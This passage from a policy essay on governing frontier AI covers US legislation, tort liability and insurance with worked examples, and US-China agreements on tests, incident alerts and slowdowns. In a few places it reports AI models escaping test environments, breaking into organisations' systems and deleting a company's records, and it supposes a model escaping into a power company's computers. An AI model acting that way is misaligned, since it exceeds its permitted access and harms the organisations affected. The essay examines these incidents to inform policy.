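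However, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers. The sponsors therefore need Republican support, and only SAFE has a Republican backer. She is Representative Maloy of Utah, who wants clear rules, an outside check on the companies' work and room for states to set their own safeguards. Other Republicans may follow her for electoral reasons. In an essay mentioned by Hashim and colleagues, Representative Nathaniel Moran argues that Republicans should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

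In the most likely bargain, which senators discussed in September, Republicans would accept a power to block models and Democrats would accept preemption of state laws. The merits of that deal depend on how soon the federal duties begin. If Congress canceled state laws on the day of signing and kept SAFE's 18-month delay, California and New York would lose their rules long before most of the federal ones took effect. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement begins.

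## Making developers pay: liability and insurance

People harmed by an AI system can already sue its developer in an American court under tort law, the mostly judge-made rules on when one person must compensate another for an injury. The prospect of paying for harm to outsiders gives developers a reason to prevent it, and no regulator has to choose the precautions in advance. But victims may be unable to prove their case, and the worst disasters would cost more than a developer could pay.

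### What a victim must prove

Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence, or carelessness, is the only basis for such a claim that clearly applies to AI developers today. The victim must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and was careless, that the carelessness caused the injury, and how much damage resulted.

The company whose records Claude Opus 4.7 deleted during a test would have an unusually strong case, because Anthropic has admitted that it left the model connected to the internet by mistake. Even so, the company might struggle to show that Anthropic owed it a duty of care. Negligence law protects people's bodies and belongings but rarely covers purely financial loss, and it is unclear whether deleted data counts as damaged property. In Ramakrishnan's example, a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent might have no claim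 even if the developer had been careless.

Most victims would know far less than the developer about what happened. Two of the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) says, "Victims can't prove what they can't see". The developer holds the training records, the test results and any internal warnings. A court can order it to hand them over, but the victim still needs an expert to interpret them. Ramakrishnan points out that many suitable experts used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, or need their permission to study new models.

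Some evidence about developers' safety testing does become public. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him, is suing OpenAI. They allege that the company cut planned safety testing from months to one week so it could launch a model a day before Google's. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

Ramakrishnan would make such cases easier by letting a jury infer carelessness from the model's behavior alone, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a serious crime. English judges allowed a similar inference in 1863, after a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse and hit a man. He did not have to show what the staff had done wrong, because barrels rarely fall out of buildings unless somebody is careless.

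A developer also can't defend itself just by saying that its competitors are equally careless. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case in which a court blamed a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio, because a radio cost much less than the lost cargo, even though most tugs didn't have one. They add that voluntary standards can serve as evidence of what is reasonable. The safety standards that six companies promised under the White House Accord could therefore matter in court.

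Courts may still ask too narrow a question, as law professor Weil argues in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger. Weil expects courts likewise to ask whether a developer used the usual safety methods, but not whether it should have released the model at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a Pennsylvania ruling that a company is negligent if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to take.

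Some victims might instead sue under product liability law, which in certain cases does not require them to prove carelessness. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product. A second model law, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), would settle the question for AI. But product liability mostly covers things companies sell, so it would not help the victims of a model that escaped during a test.

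### A company that cannot pay

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm this year. A $3 billion precaution would halve that chance. Expected harm would fall by 0.5% of $1 trillion, or $5 billion, so society would gain more than the precaution costs. But the company cannot lose more than the $100 billion it is worth. Its own expected loss would fall by only 0.5% of $100 billion, or $0.5 billion, so it would not buy the precaution.

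Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". The problem would remain even if every victim were certain to win in court.

A richer company has more to lose. Investors valued Anthropic at more than $1 trillion after its shares began trading in November 2026. A developer worth $1.5 trillion could lose the full $1 trillion in damages, so it would spend $3 billion on the precaution to save $5 billion. With these numbers, any developer worth more than $600 billion would do the same.

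However, a company's market value is not money that it can pay out. If customers left after the disaster and the company's value fell to $300 billion, the victims would receive at most $300 billion of the $1 trillion they were owed. The owners would have lost enough to make the precaution worthwhile, but the fall in the company's value would not compensate the victims.

Larger harms would also bring the original problem back. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If an AI disaster did that much harm, halving a 1% chance of it would be worth $80 billion to society but at most $7.5 billion to a company worth $1.5 trillion.

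### Three designs on the same numbers

The table shows how much a developer would save by buying the $3 billion precaution under different rules. A developer buys it only if it saves more than $3 billion.

| Rule | Developer worth $100 billion | Developer worth $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if victims can always prove carelessness | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Negligence, if they can prove it one time in four | $0.25 billion | $2.5 billion |
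| Strict liability | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Shared residual liability | $0.5 billion, plus $4.5 billion for its competitors | $5 billion |
| Insurance for the full $1 trillion, accurately priced | $5 billion | $5 billion |

American courts already apply strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness, to people who blast rock or keep tigers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would extend it to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The bill would cover only catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not avoid liability by arguing that its model had acted on its own. If it published the model's weights, it would be liable for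 foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including those caused by modified copies.

Under the bill, victims of a catastrophe would not have to prove carelessness. But the bill does not require insurance, so a company worth $100 billion would still not buy the precaution. Victims of smaller harms, probably including everyone whose systems the models broke into in 2026, would have to rely on existing law.

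Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability can even make a company near bankruptcy less careful than a negligence rule would. If a disaster would ruin the company however careful it had been, it gains little from reducing the damage, but under a negligence rule its precautions might persuade a jury that it owed nothing. In the table, a developer that always escapes liability by buying the precaution saves 1% of what it could lose instead of 0.5%.

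That advantage depends on victims being able to prove carelessness when it occurred. With these numbers, negligence gives the stronger incentive if victims succeed more than half the time, and strict liability does if they succeed less often. Nobody knows how often victims would succeed in AI cases. The rate might be fairly high after a disaster with thousands of victims, because many lawyers and prosecutors would investigate, and much lower after a hack of a single company.

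Lawmakers could also reduce liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect developers from lawsuits over critical harms if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer that qualified for this protection would save nothing in damages by buying the $3 billion precaution, unless skipping it counted as reckless.

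Under Friedman's proposal, if a developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, the other frontier companies would have to cover the rest. In the example, if five competitors split the remaining $900 billion equally, each would owe $180 billion. Halving the chance of disaster would therefore reduce each competitor's expected liability by $0.9 billion. If they paid for the whole precaution together, it would cost each of them $0.6 billion, which is less than they would save.

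The companies might not do so, because each would prefer the other four to pay. They would also need to see inside a competitor's laboratory to know which precautions it lacked. Friedman expects them to agree on audits and share safety tools, and suggests an exemption from antitrust law so that they can. A competitor worth less than $180 billion could itself go bankrupt, leaving the others with a larger bill.

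A company might also be less careful if others share the cost of its mistakes. Friedman's main answer is to make the others pay only after the responsible company has spent everything it has, so that company has as much to lose as it would under strict liability. Friedman would also set each company's share by its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from computing power, model size and AI revenue. But those factors mainly measure a company's size, so one that sealed its test environments properly would owe as much as an equally large one that did not.

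### The nuclear precedent

The third design, compulsory insurance, has a precedent in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which also makes nuclear companies share the cost of an accident. Owners of nuclear power plants must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor pay up to about $158 million per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). With 95 reactors, that comes to $15 billion. A surcharge and the private insurance bring the total to more than $16 billion, the figure given in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The owners' liability ends there, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any further damage.

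The system worked after Three Mile Island, when insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. That was less than the private insurance available at the time, so the shared part has not yet been tested. A worse accident could easily exhaust it. The Japanese government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, although part of that is for dismantling the plant.

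For AI, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar combination of limited strict liability and compulsory insurance. But if Congress capped a developer's liability at $16 billion, the precaution in the example would save the developer only $80 million, even if it was worth $1.5 trillion. Weil therefore objects in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a cap like the one for nuclear power makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing disasters. A cap can work for nuclear power because government inspectors also enforce detailed safety rules.

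Without a cap, enough insurance would be hard to find. The developer worth $100 billion would need $500 billion of cover, about 30 times the nuclear pool, on top of its own assets before the precaution paid for itself. There are also far fewer AI companies to share the cost than there are nuclear reactors.

### What insurers cover now

Insurers are reducing their cover for AI. Many business policies used to cover AI by default because nobody had thought to exclude it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for the industry, released optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. One clause excludes bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation. According to Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, commercial insurers have since moved from discussing such exclusions to using them. A lawyer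 told Carrier Management (2026) in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses.

Some policies go further, such as an exclusion from the insurer Berkley with "absolute" in its title. But the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber or property insurance may still cover lost business, for example when an AI logistics system fails and delays deliveries. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers are defining more clearly what they cover, sometimes by offering AI insurance but more often by excluding AI from coverage.

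These clauses mainly affect businesses that use AI, such as a pharmacy whose chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice. The developers OpenAI and Anthropic also cannot buy enough cover, even for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already face, according to Trout (2026) in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Trout works for a start-up that insures AI and would benefit if the market grew.

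Trout proposes a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the AI companies would own together. It would inspect its members, charge the riskier ones more and fund safety research. If the companies refused, the government could make insurance compulsory and have insurers provide it through a joint pool. The nuclear power industry has both mutuals and pools. Trout warns against waiting for a disaster, because after the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers limited or stopped terrorism cover and major building projects stalled until the government stepped in.

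Insurance improves safety only if premiums fall when a developer becomes safer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that premiums would. Cyber insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed important details, and mostly set premiums by a client's revenue or industry. They sometimes supplied lawyers who kept the findings of investigations out of the record, which protected clients from lawsuits but made it harder to learn from attacks. If AI insurers set premiums the same way, the $5 billion saving in the table would fall to zero.

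Trout replies that cyber insurers now scan their clients' systems continuously, and that testers can cheaply attack an AI model to see how it fails. Insurers have also estimated the risk of rare disasters well in the past. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, which was roughly right. The latest government report at the time estimated once in 20,000 years. This record is encouraging, but a reactor design stays the same for decades, while leading AI companies release new models every few months.

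An AI insurer would also have to define the event that triggers a payment. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) discusses how hard that is. A reactor accident happens at a known place and time, but a fraud committed with an AI system's help may look like any other fraud.

Insurance also depends on liability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) make this point to the experts who advised California on frontier AI. A developer that nobody can successfully sue has little reason to buy liability insurance, even at a reasonable premium.

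### Disputed causes and small companies

Proving what caused the harm may be harder than proving carelessness, and victims would still have to do it under strict liability. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer can log what people do with a hosted model but not with downloaded copies. Liability could therefore encourage developers to make the riskier choice of publishing weights, because victims would find it harder to trace the harm to them. The model bill's five-year rule for open weights would not solve this. A court would also struggle to collect from a Chinese company with no property in the United States.

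Courts have sometimes divided damages among manufacturers when nobody could identify which one made the product that caused the harm. In 1980 the California Supreme Court let women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug that caused cancer in some daughters, seek damages from several manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. That was fairly reasonable because the manufacturers had all sold the same drug. AI models differ too much for this to work well, and a company with many customers and good filters might pay for harm caused by a competitor with no filters.

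Strict liability could also make useful AI less available. Ramakrishnan worries about chatbots that refuse to discuss safe doses of a medicine because the developer would have to pay for every overdose. The model bill covers only catastrophes, but it adds up deaths over 12 months. A medical chatbot with 500 million users would reach the 100-death threshold if its mistakes killed one user in five million in that time, and the bill doesn't offset those deaths against the lives the chatbot saved. Weil replies that if AI is as beneficial as its supporters think, companies will still invest in it. That argument is weaker for benefits that developers can't charge for. Lawmakers could exclude cases like the medical chatbot by counting only deaths from a single event.

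Compulsory insurance might also shut out small developers. Trout expects the largest companies to insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, while smaller ones pay very high premiums or go without cover. The model bill would exempt universities and firms that only build on another company's model, so most start-ups would not be affected. The objection is less convincing for a small firm that does train a frontier model. A company worth $1 billion would save only $5 million by taking the precaution in the example, so it has the least reason to be careful with a dangerous model. If small firms were exempt, large ones could also move their riskiest work into small subsidiaries. The bill would prevent this by making a parent company liable if it manages the subsidiary's AI work day to day.

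### Paying before the disaster

Compensation comes after the harm, and money cannot undo a death. The threat of having to pay can still prevent harm, but that threat is limited to what the company can lose. Weil proposes punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, for small accidents that could easily have been much worse.

Suppose the developer worth $100 billion can expect ten such near misses for every disaster, giving it a 10% chance of a near miss this year. If it had to pay $100 billion for a near miss, its expected payment would be $10 billion, the same as the expected harm from a disaster. A precaution that halved both chances would now save the developer $5 billion, so the developer would buy it. With fewer near misses per disaster, the developer could not afford damages large enough to have this effect. Weil accepts this limit and suggests government approval of models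 as a fallback if near misses turn out to be rare.

The break-ins of 2026 are plausible near misses, but Anthropic would have had a strong reason not to search its own records if each intrusion it found there could have cost it $100 billion. Ramakrishnan expects even ordinary liability to discourage companies from investigating and disclosing risks. Legislatures could make companies liable for extra damages if they fail to search for harm or report it, so that a company that came forward would pay much less than one that was caught.

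Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing ruin from a huge lawsuit may take even larger risks while the case is under way, in the hope of earning enough to survive. After the very worst disasters, there might be no working courts in which to sue.

Weil nonetheless wants liability to be the main tool of AI governance, because it doesn't require people to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is. How much a developer pays depends on how much harm it causes. This is an advantage when the company can afford to pay for the harm, as with the $2 million break-in considered earlier, provided that victims can discover who was responsible.

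Van der Merwe and colleagues think liability should only supplement regulation, and the example supports that view for the largest harms. A regulator can order the $3 billion precaution before anyone is hurt, whether the developer is worth $100 billion or $1.5 trillion. Lawsuits can then compensate people for harms the regulator failed to prevent. Van der Merwe and colleagues would be wary of protecting a company from lawsuits just because it followed the rules. If compliance counts only as evidence of care, a company that discovers a danger the rules don't cover still has a financial reason to fix it.

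## Obligations agreed between leading countries

The US and Chinese governments can do little about careless developers in each other's country. Because those developers' failures can cause harm across borders, each government has a reason to accept a duty at home if the other accepts the same duty.

### A duty that suits both countries but neither alone

In a hypothetical example, two countries can each adopt a duty, such as thorough testing of every frontier model. Adopting it costs a country $10 billion a year and prevents $12 billion of expected harm, half at home and half in the other country. The table shows the yearly gain or loss in billions of dollars, compared with neither country adopting the duty.

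| | China adopts the duty | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| The United States adopts the duty | US +2, China +2 | US −4, China +6 |
| The United States does not | US +6, China −4 | US 0, China 0 |

The United States is $4 billion better off if it skips the duty, whatever China does, and the same is true for China. If the two governments decide separately, both therefore skip it and gain nothing, although each could have gained $2 billion if both had accepted it. AI companies face the same prisoner's dilemma.

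If each government promises to adopt the duty only if the other does, neither can end up paying alone, and their choice is between gaining $2 billion each and gaining nothing. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this approach, because a law that binds both sides can reduce the danger without the leader losing its lead.

The promise fails if a government can pretend to keep it. A country that complies while the other cheats loses $4 billion a year, so it should sign only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to comply. The cheating country gains $6 billion a year until it is caught, when the other country presumably stops complying too. If both countries comply, each earns $20 billion over a ten-year agreement, so cheating pays only if it stays hidden for more than three years and four months. If the agreement will matter for only three years, because AI is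 advancing quickly, cheating pays if it stays hidden for just over one year.

### Self-interest and responsibility

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the idea to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper by researchers at Oxford, Chinese universities and several research institutes. A low risk of an AI catastrophe benefits every country, including those that did nothing to lower it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others.

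How serious this is depends on the kind of safety work. A better method for checking models has to be invented only once, and a rich country might pay for that alone. Agreements matter most for protection against the least careful developer, because a dangerous model from any one country can harm all of them.

Some countries gain so much from a public good that they will provide it whatever others do. In the table, the United States would adopt the duty alone if doing so prevented $11 billion of harm at home instead of $6 billion. This argument from self-interest fails when the duty would prevent too little harm to the leader itself.

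The argument from responsibility bases obligations on who creates the danger. Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling safety everyone's task must not reduce the accountability of leading developers and states, which have disproportionate power to make AI safe. Climate negotiators settled a similar question with the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities". In the earlier break-even example, self-interest justified spending only $10 billion a year on a precaution worth $40 billion to the world. If the leader's own companies caused the whole risk, responsibility would justify spending the full $40 billion.

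The argument from responsibility supports stronger obligations than self-interest does, but a government has less reason to act on it, since foreigners who would suffer in a disaster don't vote in its elections. A conditional agreement secures some of these obligations through self-interest alone, because each country takes precautions in return for the other's. But two countries bargaining with each other will count only their own losses, so any benefit to a hospital in Kenya, for example, would be incidental. Blomquist and colleagues add that developing countries may fear safety rules that slow their own use of AI, so they have reasons to want a say in the terms.

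### Where the rules already resemble each other

An agreement is easier to reach if neither side has to invent new rules for it. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article reprinted by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists four dangers that governments with very different politics all mention: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. The article also finds growing agreement on size thresholds, testing before release and incident reporting.

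| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, in state laws | The same three, in guidance |
| Models singled out | Above 10^26 operations, in California and New York | Near the same mark, in guidance |
| Tests before release | Voluntary, with a focus on hacking | Compulsory, but mostly about content |
| Incident reports | Compulsory in California, and in New York from January | Guidance |

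There is a resemblance, but it is weaker than the article suggests. The California and New York definitions of catastrophic risk leave out manipulation, and the European threshold is a tenth of the American one. China and the United States also differ in what they have made compulsory. China could add weapons and hacking to a check that companies already have to pass, while the United States would first have to make its federal tests compulsory.

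The article draws on a report in which the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, proposes an international threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 operations combined with a test of what the model can do. Governments would review the threshold as methods improve.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but no second round followed. In February 2025 China signed a declaration at an AI summit in Paris that the United States refused to sign. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, they talked mainly about trade.

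The United States and China agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks would also give Washington a view of China's progress and weaknesses. The first round took place in September as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

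Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

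Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). On the same day, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. The Chinese account of his meeting with Xi describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). The dispute over American limits on chip sales continues (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

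So far, then, the two governments have promised to talk and to warn each other. Neither has promised to make its companies do anything.

### Shared tests and incident alerts

Common testing standards would require the smallest concessions. Both countries could agree on how to measure whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, for example, while keeping the most sensitive questions secret. To check that their methods match, each could test the same open-weight model and compare scores. Blomquist and colleagues include testing methods in the safety work that countries can share without making models more capable, though some advanced evaluations are harder to separate from work that improves capabilities.

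Verification is much weaker for closed models. American testers could download Kimi K3 and examine it, but Chinese testers cannot download Claude, so they would have to trust an American report or get supervised access. Even then, neither government could be sure that the other had tested its own country's unreleased models.

Incident alerts address a different danger. If a Chinese company's model escaped from a test and entered an American power company's computers, Washington might mistake it for a military attack, as Christopher LaRoche points out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (cited in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). A quick warning from Beijing, with the model's activity logs, would let American investigators compare the logs with traces in the power company's systems. A match would confirm where the intrusion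 came from but not that it was accidental, because a government could disguise a deliberate attack as an accident.

A missing alert is harder to detect than a false one. Two of the organizations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing, so neither they nor their governments could have complained that no alert came. A government also cannot pass on news of incidents it doesn't know about. Even California's reporting law did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's models, so the United States would need a broader domestic reporting rule before it could keep a serious promise to alert China.

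The new channel has no public definition of a reportable incident, and nobody has announced who will staff it or what should follow an alert. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* proposes that national AI safety institutes, including China's, exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when harm crosses a border. Regulators who received an alert would also have to act within their legal powers. The duty to act matters more in the article's example. When xAI's chatbot Grok produced thousands of sexualized images of real people every hour, regulators in many countries knew within days, but xAI restricted the images only where they were illegal.

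Communication in a crisis also depends on officials answering the phone. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore recommends that the two governments make a habit of talking before a crisis. They could start with minor incidents, where an honest report has little downside and builds a record of reliability.

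### A mutual slowdown or halt

*Pacing the Frontier* proposes first building the tools for a slowdown, which is sensible because those tools hardly exist. In a slowdown, both countries might limit the computing power of each training run and raise the limit over time. In a halt, they would forbid all runs above a fixed size.

Inspectors could begin with buildings and chips, using satellite images as Cottier and Bye did for China's Horinger site. If each of the 81,000 H100-equivalents they estimated there does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the whole site could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in

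10^26 / (81,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.1 million seconds, or about 36 days.

Allowing for uncertainty in the estimate, the time needed is between three and twelve weeks, so a yearly visit would be nearly useless. A hidden site with a tenth as many chips would need about a year, so inspectors would also have to account for chips by the thousand, perhaps through sales records and serial numbers.

Counting chips does not show what they are used for, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. The data center could save snapshots of a model during training, and inspectors could rerun short stretches of the training to check that the declared work produced the declared result. They could do this on computers inside the host country, so that no model left the building. Inspectors would still miss better methods that researchers develop in small experiments, and companies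 would worry that some inspectors were spies.

A halt is easier to check than a slowdown because any large training run breaks the rule. But a halt also gives countries more reason to cheat, because one that trained in secret would pull ahead of a rival that had stopped.

The terms of an agreement might be harder to settle than the inspections. If the United States and China both froze their computing power, the United States would keep its sevenfold advantage, which China would probably dislike. An equal cap on each training run would remove much of that advantage. In 1922 the leading naval powers limited their battleships by ratio, allowing Japan three tons for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Battleships were hard to hide, but Japan resented the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. The United States could offer China more chips in exchange for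 China accepting a lower limit, but this would shorten the American lead.

### An agreement after a disaster

Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, thinks binding rules on frontier AI are nearly impossible now and may become feasible only after a crisis, such as AI failures that freeze financial markets. It cites the precedents of the nuclear safety rules that followed Chernobyl and the banking rules that followed the 2008 crash. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl.

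That convention was modest, and other disasters have produced less. After the coronavirus pandemic, governments took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and the United States, which was leaving the World Health Organization, stayed out. An AI disaster could also divide the two leading countries if each blamed the other.

Chatham House concedes that crises have not reliably produced good rules, and thinks the result depends heavily on preparation. After a disaster, inspectors could search training records and trace chips if companies had kept the records, but nobody could reconstruct deleted logs. Governments could agree now to preserve such evidence and train inspectors, even if they agreed on no limits.

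### The case against treaties

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, welcome dialogue but oppose binding limits on American AI. They argue that countries cannot agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means, and that a treaty might restrict speech that the US Constitution protects. These objections are strong against a treaty on values but hardly apply to a duty to report that a model has broken into a foreign hospital's computers, since both governments would recognize a break-in even if their political philosophies differ.

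Their point about monitoring is more serious. Nuclear weapons are easier to monitor because they need rare and bulky materials, whereas checking an AI agreement would probably require deep access to models, data and code, which competitors are unlikely to grant. Counting chips requires less access but also verifies less. They add that training is getting cheaper, so more countries will be able to do what only a few can do now. An agreement between the two leaders would then work only until others caught up, unless it admitted new members.

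McBride and Thierer also expect authoritarian governments to cheat while the United States restricts itself. There is some precedent for this. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons program, but that treaty did not provide for inspections. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's missile factories, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles in under four years.

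Even that treaty eventually broke down. The United States accused Russia of violating it and withdrew in 2019, after giving the required six months' notice. An agreement to slow AI would need a much shorter notice period, because six months could use up most or all of the American lead.
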